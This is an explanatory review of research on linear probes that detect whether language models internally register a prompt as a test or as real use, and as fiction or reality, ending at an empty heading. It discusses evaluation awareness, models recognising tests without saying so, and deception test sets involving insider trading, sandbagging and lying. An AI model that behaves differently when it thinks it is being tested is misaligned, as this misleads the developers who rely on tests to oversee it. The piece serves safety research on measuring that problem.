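# Linear probes for fiction versus reality and testing versus deployment in language models

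## What does a linear probe for fiction or testing look for?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity, rather than its written output, as input. Researchers train probes to find out whether a model internally represents some piece of information, such as the truth of a statement or the sentiment of a review. Since 2025, a growing number of papers have applied the technique to the model's own situation. Some test whether the model's internal state differs between events that a prompt presents as real and events it presents as invented. Far more test whether it differs between testing and deployment, meaning ordinary use by real users. Nearly all the experiments use open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, with 0.1 to 70 billion parameters.

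The interest in testing comes from safety work. Developers decide whether to release a model partly on how it behaves in tests, and the results mislead them if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. Developers mostly measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute that show how this can go wrong. When the institute asked two Anthropic models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought the subject up unasked in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0%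 for Opus 4.5, so a count of spontaneous remarks would have suggested that awareness was falling.

Asking the model outright has a different problem. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that the question itself suggests to the model that a test is under way. A probe doesn't need the model to say anything. Their probe, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, separated test prompts from real requests well above chance.

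### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers; the Llama model just mentioned has 80. Each layer computes something from a token's current vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, then adds the result to the token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. "Activation" also covers other internal vectors, but most probes read the residual stream. A 50-token prompt produces 4,000 residual stream activations in an 80-layer model, each several thousand numbers long.

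Linear probes rest on the assumption that many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations, so that activations further along a given direction have more of the concept. A single number in an activation rarely means anything a person could name. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fed simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" to Llama-2 models and plotted the activations on the two axes along which they varied most. In the larger models, the true and false statements formed separate clusters. In the smallest, statements comparing two numbers clustered by superficial features such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. A linear probe could pick up either pattern, because both are linear.

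### The recipe

The commonest probe in this literature needs only averages. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, set it out compactly. They start from 16 contrastive pairs, where a contrastive pair is two prompts that differ only in the property the probe should learn. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They run all 32 through the model, record the activation of the last token at a given layer, and compute

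v = (1/n) · Σ [ a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻) ]

where a(x) is the activation for prompt x, xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the deployment and the evaluation version of pair i, and n is 16. Averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the averages, so v is a difference-in-means direction: the mean activation of one class minus the mean activation of the other. Dividing v by its own length gives a direction v̂ of length one. The score of a new prompt is then

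s(x) = a(x) · v̂

the dot product, which measures how far the activation reaches along the direction. Whatever part of the activation lies at right angles to v̂ has no effect on the score. Repeating all this at every layer gives one probe per layer.

The order of the classes in the subtraction is a convention, so the same sign can mean opposite things in different papers. Heidari and colleagues put deployment first, which makes a high score in their paper mean "more like deployment".

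The researcher needs a threshold to turn a score into a classification. The midpoint between the two classes' average scores will do. Nguyen and colleagues instead pick the threshold that maximises Youden's J on a labelled set, then use it for every other dataset. Youden's J is the share of test prompts correctly classified as tests, plus the share of deployment prompts correctly classified as deployment, minus one.

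Their contrastive pairs are odder than the pairs above. In the set they rely on most, both members of a pair contain the same question, roughly whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. Only the answer differs, with "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. They record the activation at the answer letter, and they balance the answers between (A) and (B) so that the letter doesn't reveal the answer. The resulting direction runs from denying a test to affirming one. Only results on other prompts can show whether it also runs from real use to testing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 203 questions for 15 models.

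### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. Two test prompts have activations (3,1) and (5,1), and two deployment prompts have activations (1,1) and (1,3). The test mean is (4,1) and the deployment mean is (1,2). Subtracting the deployment mean from the test mean gives (3,−1), which has length √10. Dividing by that length gives the direction (3,−1)/√10, or roughly (0.95, −0.32).

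The test prompts score 2.53 and 4.43 when projected onto the probe direction, and the deployment prompts score 0.63 and 0. The class averages are 3.48 and 0.32, with a midpoint of 1.90. A new prompt at (3,2) scores (3·3 − 1·2)/√10 = 7/√10 = 2.21, which is above the midpoint, so the probe classifies it as a test prompt.

The first coordinate could represent the model's sense that somebody is testing it. If both test prompts happened to be multiple-choice and both deployment prompts were chat, it could equally represent whether the prompt has a multiple-choice layout. The four points, the direction, the threshold and the verdict on the new prompt would be the same either way. A feature of wording, layout or length that correlates with the label but isn't what the label means is called a surface cue, and the calculation alone can't be used to distinguish it from what the label means. *Is Evaluation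 Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses "evaluation" and "deployment" for a prompt's purpose and "format" for its layout, and finds that probes trained in the usual way mostly follow the layout.

Devbunova's probes are logistic regressions, the main alternative to subtracting means. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels, so examples near the boundary affect it most, whereas every example counts equally in the difference in means. On the four points above, a logistic regression with no penalty on large weights ends up with the direction (1,0) and a boundary at 2. It ignores the second coordinate because the closest points with opposite labels, (3,1) and (1,1), differ only in the first. Both probes classify a prompt at (3,2) as a test. The logistic regression also classifies a prompt at (3,5) as a test, but the difference in means gives it a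 score of 1.26 and classifies it as deployment.

Marks and Tegmark argue for the difference in means because logistic regression can tilt the probe away from the direction the researcher wants. This happens when a second feature varies in the data and its direction is not at right angles to the wanted one, because tilting the probe reduces the interference. In their experiments, the difference in means classified about as well as the alternatives and had more effect on the model's output when they edited activations along it. Logistic regression can also overfit. With 32 prompts and several thousand dimensions, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, and logistic regression can find it. Neither method prevents the probe from picking up surface cues.

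A second choice is which tokens to read. A model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt. Heidari and colleagues and Devbunova both read that token. Nguyen and colleagues score every token and average the scores, which is the same as scoring the average activation because the score is linear. Averaging makes the result less dependent on how the prompt happens to end, but it dilutes the effect of a single revealing phrase in a long prompt. The choice can decide the result. In the middle layers of Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, Heidari and colleagues found that the average over tokens separated evaluation from deployment, while the last token was almost uninformative.

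### AUROC, and values below one half

Papers in this area mostly report a probe's quality as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random item of one class above a random item of the other. A perfect probe gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

Continuing the example, suppose two new test prompts are at (3,2) and (2,3), with scores of 2.21 and 0.95, and two new deployment prompts are at (1,2) and (2,1), with scores of 0.32 and 1.58. The test prompt scores higher in three of the four possible test-deployment pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If all four scores were 2 higher, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but every prompt would be above the old threshold of 1.90 and the probe would classify them all as tests. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks prompts, without using a threshold, so a probe with a good AUROC may still do badly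 as a monitor that has to classify each prompt.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the classes in reverse. Reversing the direction in the example changes the AUROC to 0.25 without changing the information in the scores. How much this matters depends on whether the sign was meant to indicate a class. If the training pairs fixed which end is "test", a value well below 0.5 on new data means that the probe separates the classes but labels them the wrong way round. Heidari and colleagues find values below chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models.

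Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, suggests that the direction's sign can flip because the procedure builds the direction at the answer token but scores new prompts over all their tokens. He therefore reads AUROC as separability "up to polarity". Chaudhary and colleagues go further and report only the distance from 0.5, so that 0.2 and 0.8 both count as 0.3. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, uses the same statistic and notes that it ignores the direction's sign. A score that ignores the sign is reasonable evidence that two sets of prompts differ inside the model, but weaker evidence that the direction means "test", since a direction with that meaning should point the same way on new prompts as on the old ones.

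### Kinds of unreal situation

"Not real" covers several things that a model might well treat differently. Most examples below come from the datasets Nguyen and colleagues used.

| Situation | Example | Events presented as invented? | Test or deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | A user asks for a short story | Yes | Either |
| Role-play | The model plays a student explaining a missing science project to a teacher | Yes | Either; this one is a test of lying |
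| Hypothetical | A request that opens by calling itself hypothetical | Yes | Either |
| Benchmark item | How many hair clips did Natalia sell in April and May? | Beside the point | Test |
| Staged scenario | An automated stock trader acts on an insider tip, then has to report to its boss | No, it should pass as real | Test |

The first three rows have a fictional frame, which is anything in a prompt that presents its events as invented. The staged scenario has no such frame, even though its events are as invented as the story's, because its designers want to see what the model would do if it took them as real. So a probe for testing could correctly flag the stock-trading transcript even if a probe for fictional frames correctly did not.

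Fiction and testing also occur separately in ordinary prompts. Someone who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story is a real user asking for fiction. Nguyen and colleagues label a request for a ten-line poem as deployment, while one of their test sets includes a factual question about where on the body the carotid pulse can be found. If each probe detects the property it is named for, a fiction probe trained on stories against news reports should flag only the poem request, and a testing probe trained on benchmarks against chat logs should flag only the pulse question.

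Some behavioural evidence suggests that models treat these framings differently. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 models 200 harmful requests under several framings and measured how often the models complied. Telling a model that the situation was real lowered average compliance by 5.8 percentage points, and telling it that a grader would assess the response lowered it by 4.8 points. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few mid-sized models, including by 30 points in Qwen2-7B. If the models placed prompts on one scale from real to unreal, "this is real" and "this is graded" should have opposite effects, but on average both lowered compliance. Both phrases may simply make a model more careful, and compliance rates are only indirect evidence about activations.

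The categories overlap slightly. In a separate run on one model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, Nayan and colleagues framed each of 2,587 tasks once as real and once as hypothetical. Under the hypothetical framing, outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%, and signs of evaluation awareness in the model's reasoning rose from 1.7% to 3.9%. The model seems slightly more likely to take a hypothetical task for a test, though its reasoning showed no sign of this in the great majority of cases.

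### Where the labels come from

Researchers can't directly observe whether a model interpreted a particular prompt as a test, so to train or score a probe they have to label the prompts by something they can observe. There are three usual candidates.

The prompt can state the setting explicitly, as in the pairs about a real user and an AI evaluator, which keeps everything else equal. But most tests are not labelled as tests, and a direction that responds to the mention of an evaluator may not detect a test that the model would have to recognise from hints.

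The label can instead come from the prompt's dataset, with benchmarks counted as tests and logs of real conversations as deployment. Heidari and colleagues, for example, score their probes on how well they distinguish prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from those in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Donnelly and colleagues object that such labels record where a prompt came from but not how the model interpreted it. Users try jailbreaks on public chatbots, so some "deployment" prompts look just like safety tests, and a model may treat a benchmark item as an everyday request. Benchmarks and chat logs also tend to differ in style.

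The last candidate is what the model itself says about being tested. A researcher can ask the model, which changes the input, or wait for verbalised awareness, an explicit statement in its reasoning or answer that it may be in a test. Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem trained probes on reasoning text of this kind. If the researcher waits and the model recognises a test without saying so, the example gets the wrong label. Donnelly and colleagues also distinguish remarks that somebody is evaluating the model from remarks that the prompt looks like a test question, though both count as the model saying it was a test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen3.5-27B remarked that the prompt looked like a test question in 34.5% of cases and never remarked that somebody was evaluating it. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it made the first remark in 0.5% of cases and the second in 14.0%.

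Much of the published evidence depends on one set labelled by source. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues released in 2024, has a part called stages_oversight, here the SAD oversight set. It contains 400 items, which Manek says are split into 200 evaluation and 200 deployment. A typical deployment item asks for a lecture on the critical path method, a technique for planning projects. Nguyen, Chaudhary, Manek and Noël all score their probes on this set. Nguyen and colleagues also use it to pick the best layer and the threshold, and they train one group of probes on 280 of its items. According to Noël, the deployment items are real user requests, and the testing items are synthetic multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation. A first coordinate that recorded only multiple-choice layout would therefore do very well on this set.

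## Can a probe separate test prompts from real use?

Probes can separate test prompts from real use on the datasets researchers have tried, though with many errors. Most of the evidence comes from two groups. One trained hundreds of probes on a single large model, and the other applied one method to six models. Most of the training prompts were short questions or statements, and both groups evaluated their probes on quite different text, such as maths problems and chat logs.

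### 480 probes on one model

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) worked with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a version of the paper introduced above. They assembled five sets of questions and, as described earlier, built each contrastive pair from one question with two different answers. They used one set, from the SAD oversight set, in two ways, which made six training sets in total.

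| Training set | Questions | The two answers in a pair | AUROC at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Contrastive | 203 | "Yes" and "No" to whether the model knows it is under evaluation | 0.816 |
| SAD, correct choice | 280 | The right and the wrong answer to whether a prompt comes from testing or deployment | 0.829 |
| SAD, test or deploy | 280 | "Testing" and "Deployment", as answers to the same question | below 0.794 |
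| Theory of Mind vs ShareGPT | 538 | A textbook reasoning problem and a real user's request, as answers to which of them comes from a test | 0.794 |
| Truthful Statements | 612 | "Yes" and "No" to whether a factual statement is true | 0.795 |
| Ambiguous Statements | 157 | Two irrelevant statements, one to choose if tested and the other to choose if deployed | below 0.794 |

Nguyen and colleagues trained a probe on each of six training sets at each of the model's 80 layers, for a total of 480 probes. They scored all of them on the SAD oversight set and kept the best probe for each training set. The six selected probes had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829. The four best came from layers 23 and 24, and the weakest came from layer 71.

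With 200 items in each class, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the order of the top four means little. Their training data are more revealing. Take the winner, SAD correct choice, which subtracts the activation for the wrong answer from the activation for the right one. Writing a(Testing) for the activation at the letter that stands for "Testing", the differences are

testing item: a(Testing) − a(Deployment)

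deployment item: a(Deployment) − a(Testing)

If the 280 items divide evenly between the classes, as the full 400 do, these differences largely cancel in the average, leaving mostly what right answers have in common, whether the right answer is "Testing" or "Deployment". Yet this direction did better than the one that always subtracts "Deployment" from "Testing".

The result for Truthful Statements is just as odd. Its questions ask whether claims such as "Cells are the complex units of life" are true, which has nothing to do with testing, yet its probe scored within 0.021 of Simple Contrastive's.

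One possible explanation is that the two halves of the SAD oversight set differ along many directions at once. Benchmark items tend to contain claims that are right or wrong, while a request for a lecture doesn't, so a direction for correctness might separate the two on that basis alone. The system prompt may also have contributed. *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, an unsigned blog post that repeats the procedure on Google's Gemma models, reports that Nguyen and colleagues built their directions under a system prompt that told the model to guess whether a text came from testing or deployment. If that instruction also preceded the true-or-false questions, they were more related to testing than they look. Either way, a high AUROC on this set is weak evidence that a direction has much to do with testing in particular.

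### Choosing the layer on the set that gives the score

Nguyen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.829 on the same SAD oversight set that they used to choose the layer and the threshold. They list all 400 items in the set as validation items, so the score probably covers some items that were also used to train the probe. They calculated their metrics both with and without the SAD data to guard against this.

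Choosing the best of 80 layers inflates the score even for a probe that has never met the items. How much it does so is easy to estimate. The AUROC of a probe with no information at all still varies around 0.5, and with 200 items in each class its standard deviation is

√(401 / (12 · 200 · 200)) ≈ 0.029

The best of 80 such probes would score about 0.57 on average if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so picking the best layer inflates the score by less than that figure implies. Luck in choosing the layer therefore can't explain a score of 0.816, or even 0.642.

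The more serious problem is that the chosen layer is the one that best fits this dataset, including its quirks. If activations at layer 23 separate multiple-choice questions from chat requests especially well, layer 23 is more likely to be chosen for that reason. Testing how well the probe works elsewhere requires prompts that weren't used to choose the layer.

In a poster on the same work, *Probing and Steering LLM Evaluation Awareness*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues report that the Simple Contrastive probe has a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.86 at its best threshold. It therefore gets 69% of one class and 86% of the other right, or 310 of the 400 items, but the poster doesn't specify which class is which. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such probes could monitor a model live. At this threshold, the probe would mistake either 14% or 31% of ordinary requests for tests. These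 figures come from the same data used to choose the threshold, so the probe would probably do worse on new data.

The sign of the probe's scores is also unclear. In the training pairs, the answer that affirms a test is the positive entry, so test prompts should score high. But when Nguyen and colleagues apply the probe to deception tests, they treat scores below the threshold as test-like. They may have subtracted in the other order. This could also be the sign flip that Manek describes, in which case the direction no longer has the meaning its training pairs gave it.

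### What the baselines rule out

Nguyen and colleagues compared the Simple Contrastive probe with several simpler classifiers on the SAD oversight set. Its AUROC of 0.816 was well above all of them:

- random directions at the same layer, with statistics matched to the trained probe: 0.517
- the length of the prompt: 0.584
- the number of special characters: 0.598
- "contextless" probes, built from the difference between "Yes" and "No" answers without the questions: 0.682

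The average AUROC of random directions is not very informative, because it is close to 0.5 on any dataset, however easy the dataset is to separate. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, so scores above and below 0.5 cancel out in the average. It would be more useful to know how far individual random directions fall from 0.5.

The contextless probes contain nothing about evaluation, but they recover more than half of the trained probe's margin over guessing (0.182 out of 0.316). Presumably some difference between the two kinds of prompt corresponds to the difference between affirming and denying. The questions about evaluation add the rest, but Truthful Statements adds nearly as much, which makes it harder to credit the gain to the questions' content.

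Nguyen and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that the probe has learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and isn't just exploiting spurious correlations. But the baselines show only that neither length nor special characters alone can explain the score. Neither baseline measures whether a prompt is multiple-choice, whether it is a question or a request, or how formally it is written.

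### Transfer to benchmarks and user queries

The better evidence comes from other datasets. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the layers and thresholds, then applied the six probes to three benchmarks: 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 2,700 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which spans over a hundred subjects. To represent deployment, they used 500 real user queries from WildChat and 1,000 prompts from Alpaca. Alpaca is a collection of short instructions rather than a log of real conversations, so it represents deployment less closely.

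Each set contains prompts from only one class, so its result is the share of prompts that the probe classifies correctly. The results are only meaningful when compared across the two classes, because a probe that classified every prompt as a test would get 100% on all three benchmarks and 0% on WildChat and Alpaca.

Simple Contrastive transferred best, with high accuracy on several of the datasets, followed by SAD correct choice. The other probes were less consistent. The transfer counts in Simple Contrastive's favour because its training pairs contain no maths, science or user requests. Nguyen and colleagues used this probe for the rest of the study because it transferred best, even though another probe scored higher on the SAD oversight set.

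However, the selection procedure had already used material from WildChat, because Laine and colleagues took the deployment half of the SAD oversight set from it. The WildChat queries therefore test the probe on more of the same material. The three benchmarks and Alpaca are more independent checks. Laine and colleagues took the testing half from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models; model-written evaluations from Anthropic; and WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. This half is more varied than Noël's description suggests.

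To see what the probe responds to, Nguyen and colleagues looked at the 20 highest and 20 lowest activations across the datasets. Prompts that the probe classified as deployment tended to be slightly shorter, and those it classified as tests often had more structure or formatting. The errors showed the same pattern. For example, the probe classified a prompt from a deployment set as a test when it asked for the three least common values in a list of numbers. The prompt looks like a benchmark problem, and a person without the label might well have made the same guess. This kind of error is equally compatible with a probe that tracks how test-like a prompt seems and one that tracks lists of numbers.

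### The probe on deception tests

The most cited use of the probe is on safety evaluations. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* hypothesizes that prompts that don't look like real-world prompts should score as more test-like. Nguyen and colleagues applied Simple Contrastive to four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception, with Alpaca as a control.

| Set | Prompts | Situation | Classified as test-like |
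|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading | 1,494 | A stock-trading agent has acted on an insider tip and must report to its boss | 100% |
| Sandbagging | 1,000 | The model has instructions to do badly on questions about dangerous capabilities | 94.2% |
| Roleplaying | 371 | The model plays a character who has a reason to lie | 80.59% |
| AI Liar | 270 | The model has an incentive to lie, such as a doctor AI that earns a reward if the patient picks the less successful treatment | 37.04% |

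The poster's overall figure of 77.8% is close to the plain average of the four shares. Counting every prompt equally gives about 90%, because Insider Trading is the largest set. Neither number is very meaningful when the sets differ this much.

Nguyen and colleagues read the results as a warning that current deception tests may already look artificial to models. They suggest that AI Liar fares better because its prompts are more concise and closer to real situations.

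Those two suggestions have different implications. A test designer would want the probe to detect realism, but conciseness is a surface cue, and deployment-like prompts also tended to be shorter elsewhere in their data. Length alone is a poor classifier on the SAD oversight set, but it could still matter here, where one set consists of long transcripts and another of prompts a few sentences long.

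The 100% for Insider Trading is also weaker evidence than it looks. All 1,494 prompts are versions of one scenario, so the result is closer to a single observation than to 1,494 separate ones. The Sandbagging prompts come partly from WMDP, one of the benchmarks used for the testing half of the SAD oversight set. The published example is a multiple-choice question that asks for the answer inside special tags, and it would be surprising if the probe did not flag it.

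Another problem is that the threshold comes from short prompts. As in the earlier worked example, a shift that moves every score in a dataset by the same amount can push all of them across a fixed threshold. Alpaca is a partial control for this because its scores stay apart from those of the deception sets, but its prompts are short instructions. A fairer control for the trading scenario would be long transcripts of an AI agent doing real office work, with emails and market data, that nobody wrote as a test. If the probe classified those transcripts as deployment, the 100% result would be much harder to dismiss.

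The probe also seems to respond to something other than testing. In Insider Trading and Sandbagging, researchers had another model write honest and deceptive versions of the replies. Conversations with deceptive replies tended to score as more test-like, although a probe that detected only testing should score both versions alike, since they belong to the same test. Perhaps a scripted lie makes the conversation look more staged. The probe's direction may also carry some information about honesty, which would fit the good score of the Truthful Statements probe on the other dataset. Nguyen and colleagues say the pattern needs more investigation before anyone can make stronger claims.

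They also question how far the findings generalise. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct may be less aware of evaluations than the frontier models of 2025, and a single direction may not capture everything the model represents about evaluations. Testing and deployment can also overlap, for example when a company monitors and grades a deployed model. They write that the difference between benchmark entries and user queries "merely scratches the surface" of the problem, because the cases that worry safety researchers most are long agentic tasks built to tempt a model into misbehaving. They call for more baselines and other ways of training the probe, including logistic regression. Steering with the probes had little effect on the model's behaviour.

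### One recipe on six models

A result on one model might not hold for others. Heidari and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on six models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Olmo3-7B, Olmo3-32B, Gemma4-31B and the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron. They used a single direction per layer, computed from the 16 pairs about real users and AI evaluators, which they took from earlier work on steering. None of the pairs came from the datasets they used to score the probe.

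They set a threshold using a calibration set of 200 WildChat prompts, 100 GSM8K problems and 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The test set had 100 prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK and 100 other WildChat prompts. They drew a new test set for each of 10 random seeds and averaged the results. This setup is stricter than Nguyen and colleagues' in one useful way, because the benchmark in the test set was not used in calibration.

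In all six models, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7. An AUROC of 0.7 means the probe ranks a random MASK prompt and a random WildChat prompt in the wrong order 30% of the time. That is a modest score, since most readers could easily tell the two collections apart. But the direction comes from only 32 short prompts, and Heidari and colleagues did not fit it to either collection. When they measured accuracy at the calibrated threshold instead, the curves across layers looked much the same.

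The choice of layer is again a weak point. The test prompts weren't used to build the direction, but the best layer is the one that scores highest on them. Averaging over 10 test sets makes a high score by chance unlikely, but the result still benefits from choosing among dozens of layers, some of which separate MASK from WildChat in the expected direction and some in reverse.

As a control, Heidari and colleagues repeated the classification with random directions, drawing a new one for each seed. The average AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer, as it would for random directions on any data. The results for individual seeds are more informative, and they also stayed close to 0.5 in all six models. So the two collections don't differ so much that any direction would separate them, and the direction from the 16 pairs does better than chance. A stricter control would use a direction from 16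 pairs that differ in some unrelated respect, such as whether the speaker is a teacher or a nurse. Unlike a random direction, it would have a meaning, and it might separate the collections for reasons unrelated to evaluation.

Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks and WildChat differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the probe is unlikely to depend on these features because the two prompts in each training pair match on all three. The matching is a good reason to think that the training prompts didn't introduce these features into the direction, but the direction could still respond to them in the test set. The activations for "AI evaluator" and "real user" may differ in formality as well as in meaning, and benchmark prompts are more formal than chat. A direction that captured both differences would separate the test set even if only formality mattered there.

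Many of MASK's test prompts are also role-plays. In one, the model plays a supermarket manager whose boss wants him to blame the shop's closure on the safety of the area instead of on money. WildChat contains role-play too, but if it is less common there, a probe that detected fictional framing would also do well on this comparison.

The Nemotron results suggest that the direction doesn't always mean "test", even where it separates the prompts. With the last token, the AUROC is about 0.8 in the earliest layers, then drops to chance. From the middle layers onwards, the average over tokens does separate the prompts, but its AUROC is about 0.3, which is below chance. Calibration on GSM8K and TruthfulQA had fixed which side counted as evaluation, and MASK fell on the other side. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is real but that its sign depends on the benchmark.

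They also followed the two Olmo models through training, using the intermediate versions their developers publish. The probe already separates the prompts to some extent in the base models, which have learned only to predict text. It does clearly better after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, and changes little after that. The directions from the three later stages are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to the base model's direction is only 0.72 in the smaller Olmo and 0.83 in the larger. Because a base model hasn't been trained as an assistant that people test and then deploy, the probe is more likely to be detecting the model's knowledge about kinds of text than a view of its own situation. Fine-tuning may build on that knowledge or just make it easier for the probe to detect.

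### Labels that the model may not share

Both groups label each prompt by its source, and Donnelly and colleagues' objection to such labels applies particularly to WildChat. Qwen3.5-27B's output mentioned being evaluated on 9.5% of WildChat prompts but on no MMLU prompts. WildChat may also lean towards toxic requests because its users are anonymous. On prompts like these, a probe that perfectly tracked the model's own judgement would lose accuracy, while one that tracked whether a prompt looks like a benchmark could gain it.

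The two experiments show that linear probes can partly separate the benchmark prompts from the user prompts in these datasets in seven open-weight models, and that a few dozen to a few hundred simple questions are enough to train such a probe. They don't show which of the many differences between the datasets the probes detect. Testing the same probes on more existing datasets wouldn't answer this because, as Devbunova points out, those datasets rarely separate being a test from being in benchmark format. Answering it would require test and deployment prompts in the same format.

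## Do models represent fiction differently from reality?

There is much less evidence about fiction than about testing. The obvious experiment is to train a probe to distinguish stories from news reports, or role-play from sincere requests, and then score it on new prompts of both kinds. Published examples are hard to find. Researchers have mostly tested related distinctions, such as between real and fictional names, or possible and impossible events. Models do represent some of these distinctions, but that doesn't show whether they represent a conversation as make-believe.

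### What a fiction probe could be detecting

A probe that separates fiction from fact might be responding to an implausible event, a fiction the model knows from its training data, or the user and the model making something up together. A prompt can have any one of these features without the others.

| Prompt | Implausible event? | Known fiction? | Make-believe conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worried parent asks whether a baby can be born with wings | Yes | No | No |
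| A quiz player asks who shares a flat with Sherlock Holmes | No | Yes | No |
| A user asks the model to play a shopkeeper who has run out of bread | No | No | Yes |

A direction for impossible events should pick out the question about wings, but it would be no evidence that the model represents the shopkeeper scene as pretence, because nothing impossible happens in the shop. A direction for known fiction wouldn't be evidence of that either, since the shopkeeper isn't from any book. A probe that did detect the role-play should not respond to the Holmes question, because the quiz player wants a correct answer.

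### Real, fictional and made-up names

The nearest thing to a direct probe comes from *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026), which studies a side effect of fine-tuning. The researchers found that training a model on invented documents to change what it believes can also make it treat unrelated invented things as real. To measure this effect, they assembled 50 real entities, such as Princess Diana and penicillin, 49 fictional ones, such as Sherlock Holmes and the Millennium Falcon, and 47 made-up ones with no match in a web search, such as Orrenhaus Labs.

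They didn't train a probe on fiction. They trained logistic regressions on 1,600 true and false statements about translations, number comparisons, cities and general facts. They then applied these truth probes to four statements about each entity E:

- "E exists in the real world."
- "E is fictional."
- "E exists in reality, in fiction, or in legend."
- "E is nonexistent both in reality and in fiction."

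They reversed the scores for "is fictional" and "is nonexistent" so that a high score always indicated existence. In unmodified Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, the probes separated real entities from the other two groups with an AUROC of 0.84.

That number is harder to interpret than it looks. Sherlock Holmes does exist "in reality, in fiction, or in legend", and so does Princess Diana. A probe that judged truth perfectly would therefore give them the same score on the two statements that mention both reality and fiction, and would separate them only on the other two. If each statement counts as one item, as Nutter and colleagues describe, the AUROC for real entities against known fiction would be

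½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 0.75

while the AUROC against made-up entities would be 1. They don't split the 0.84 by group, but they do so for the fine-tuned versions of both models. In Llama, known fiction gets between 0.74 and 0.76 and made-up entities between 0.85 and 0.92, which is roughly what a good truth probe should produce. In Qwen, the values for known fiction range from 0.64 to 0.86. Nutter and colleagues call fictional entities the hard case, but some of that difficulty may come from the choice of statements.

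Asking the model directly gave a much clearer separation than the probe did. On questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?", Qwen3-14B gave "real" an average probability of 91% for real entities and about 6% for each of the other two groups. The probe's averages were 76% for real entities and 45% for made-up ones. The comparison somewhat favors asking, because Nutter and colleagues kept only the question wordings and entities that the unmodified models handled well.

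The fine-tuned models provide weak evidence on whether the probe tracks the model's beliefs or just the familiarity of a name. After the usual form of the training, the probe's AUROC on Qwen fell from 0.84 to 0.65, and the probability that the model answered "real" for made-up entities rose from 6% to 60%. The names were the same as before, so their familiarity alone can't explain the fall. But the probe's scores changed differently from the model's answers, rising only from 45% to 50% for made-up entities and falling from 76% to 60% for real ones. The probe also got worse at ordinary facts, so part of the fall in AUROC may have occurred because a probe trained on the original model no longer fitted the fine-tuned one.

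Other work compares real names with invented ones that a model can't have seen, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference reflects fiction or the model's ignorance of the name. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts the activations for two matched prompts and finds the words that the difference would make the model predict. When Tesla is compared with the invented name Vogelkirche, the Tesla side gives words such as "alternating" and "electric", while the Vogelkirche side gives only pieces of the name. Relative to the size of the activation, the difference averaged 0.98 between a real and an invented name and 0.70 between two real names. The paper treats these figures as suggestive because the real and invented prompts also differed more in length than the pairs of real names did.

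*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) lists six ways to distinguish real from fake names using a model. One is a linear probe. Another is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. This feature is active mainly on names the model doesn't recognise. A third is the size of the name's input embedding (the vector a token has before the first layer), which is smaller for unknown names. The model hasn't computed anything at that point, so this signal can only reflect the token itself. A probe for fake names could therefore be measuring little more than rarity. If so, it should classify Sherlock Holmes as real, because the name is fictional but common.

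### Relabelling fiction as true

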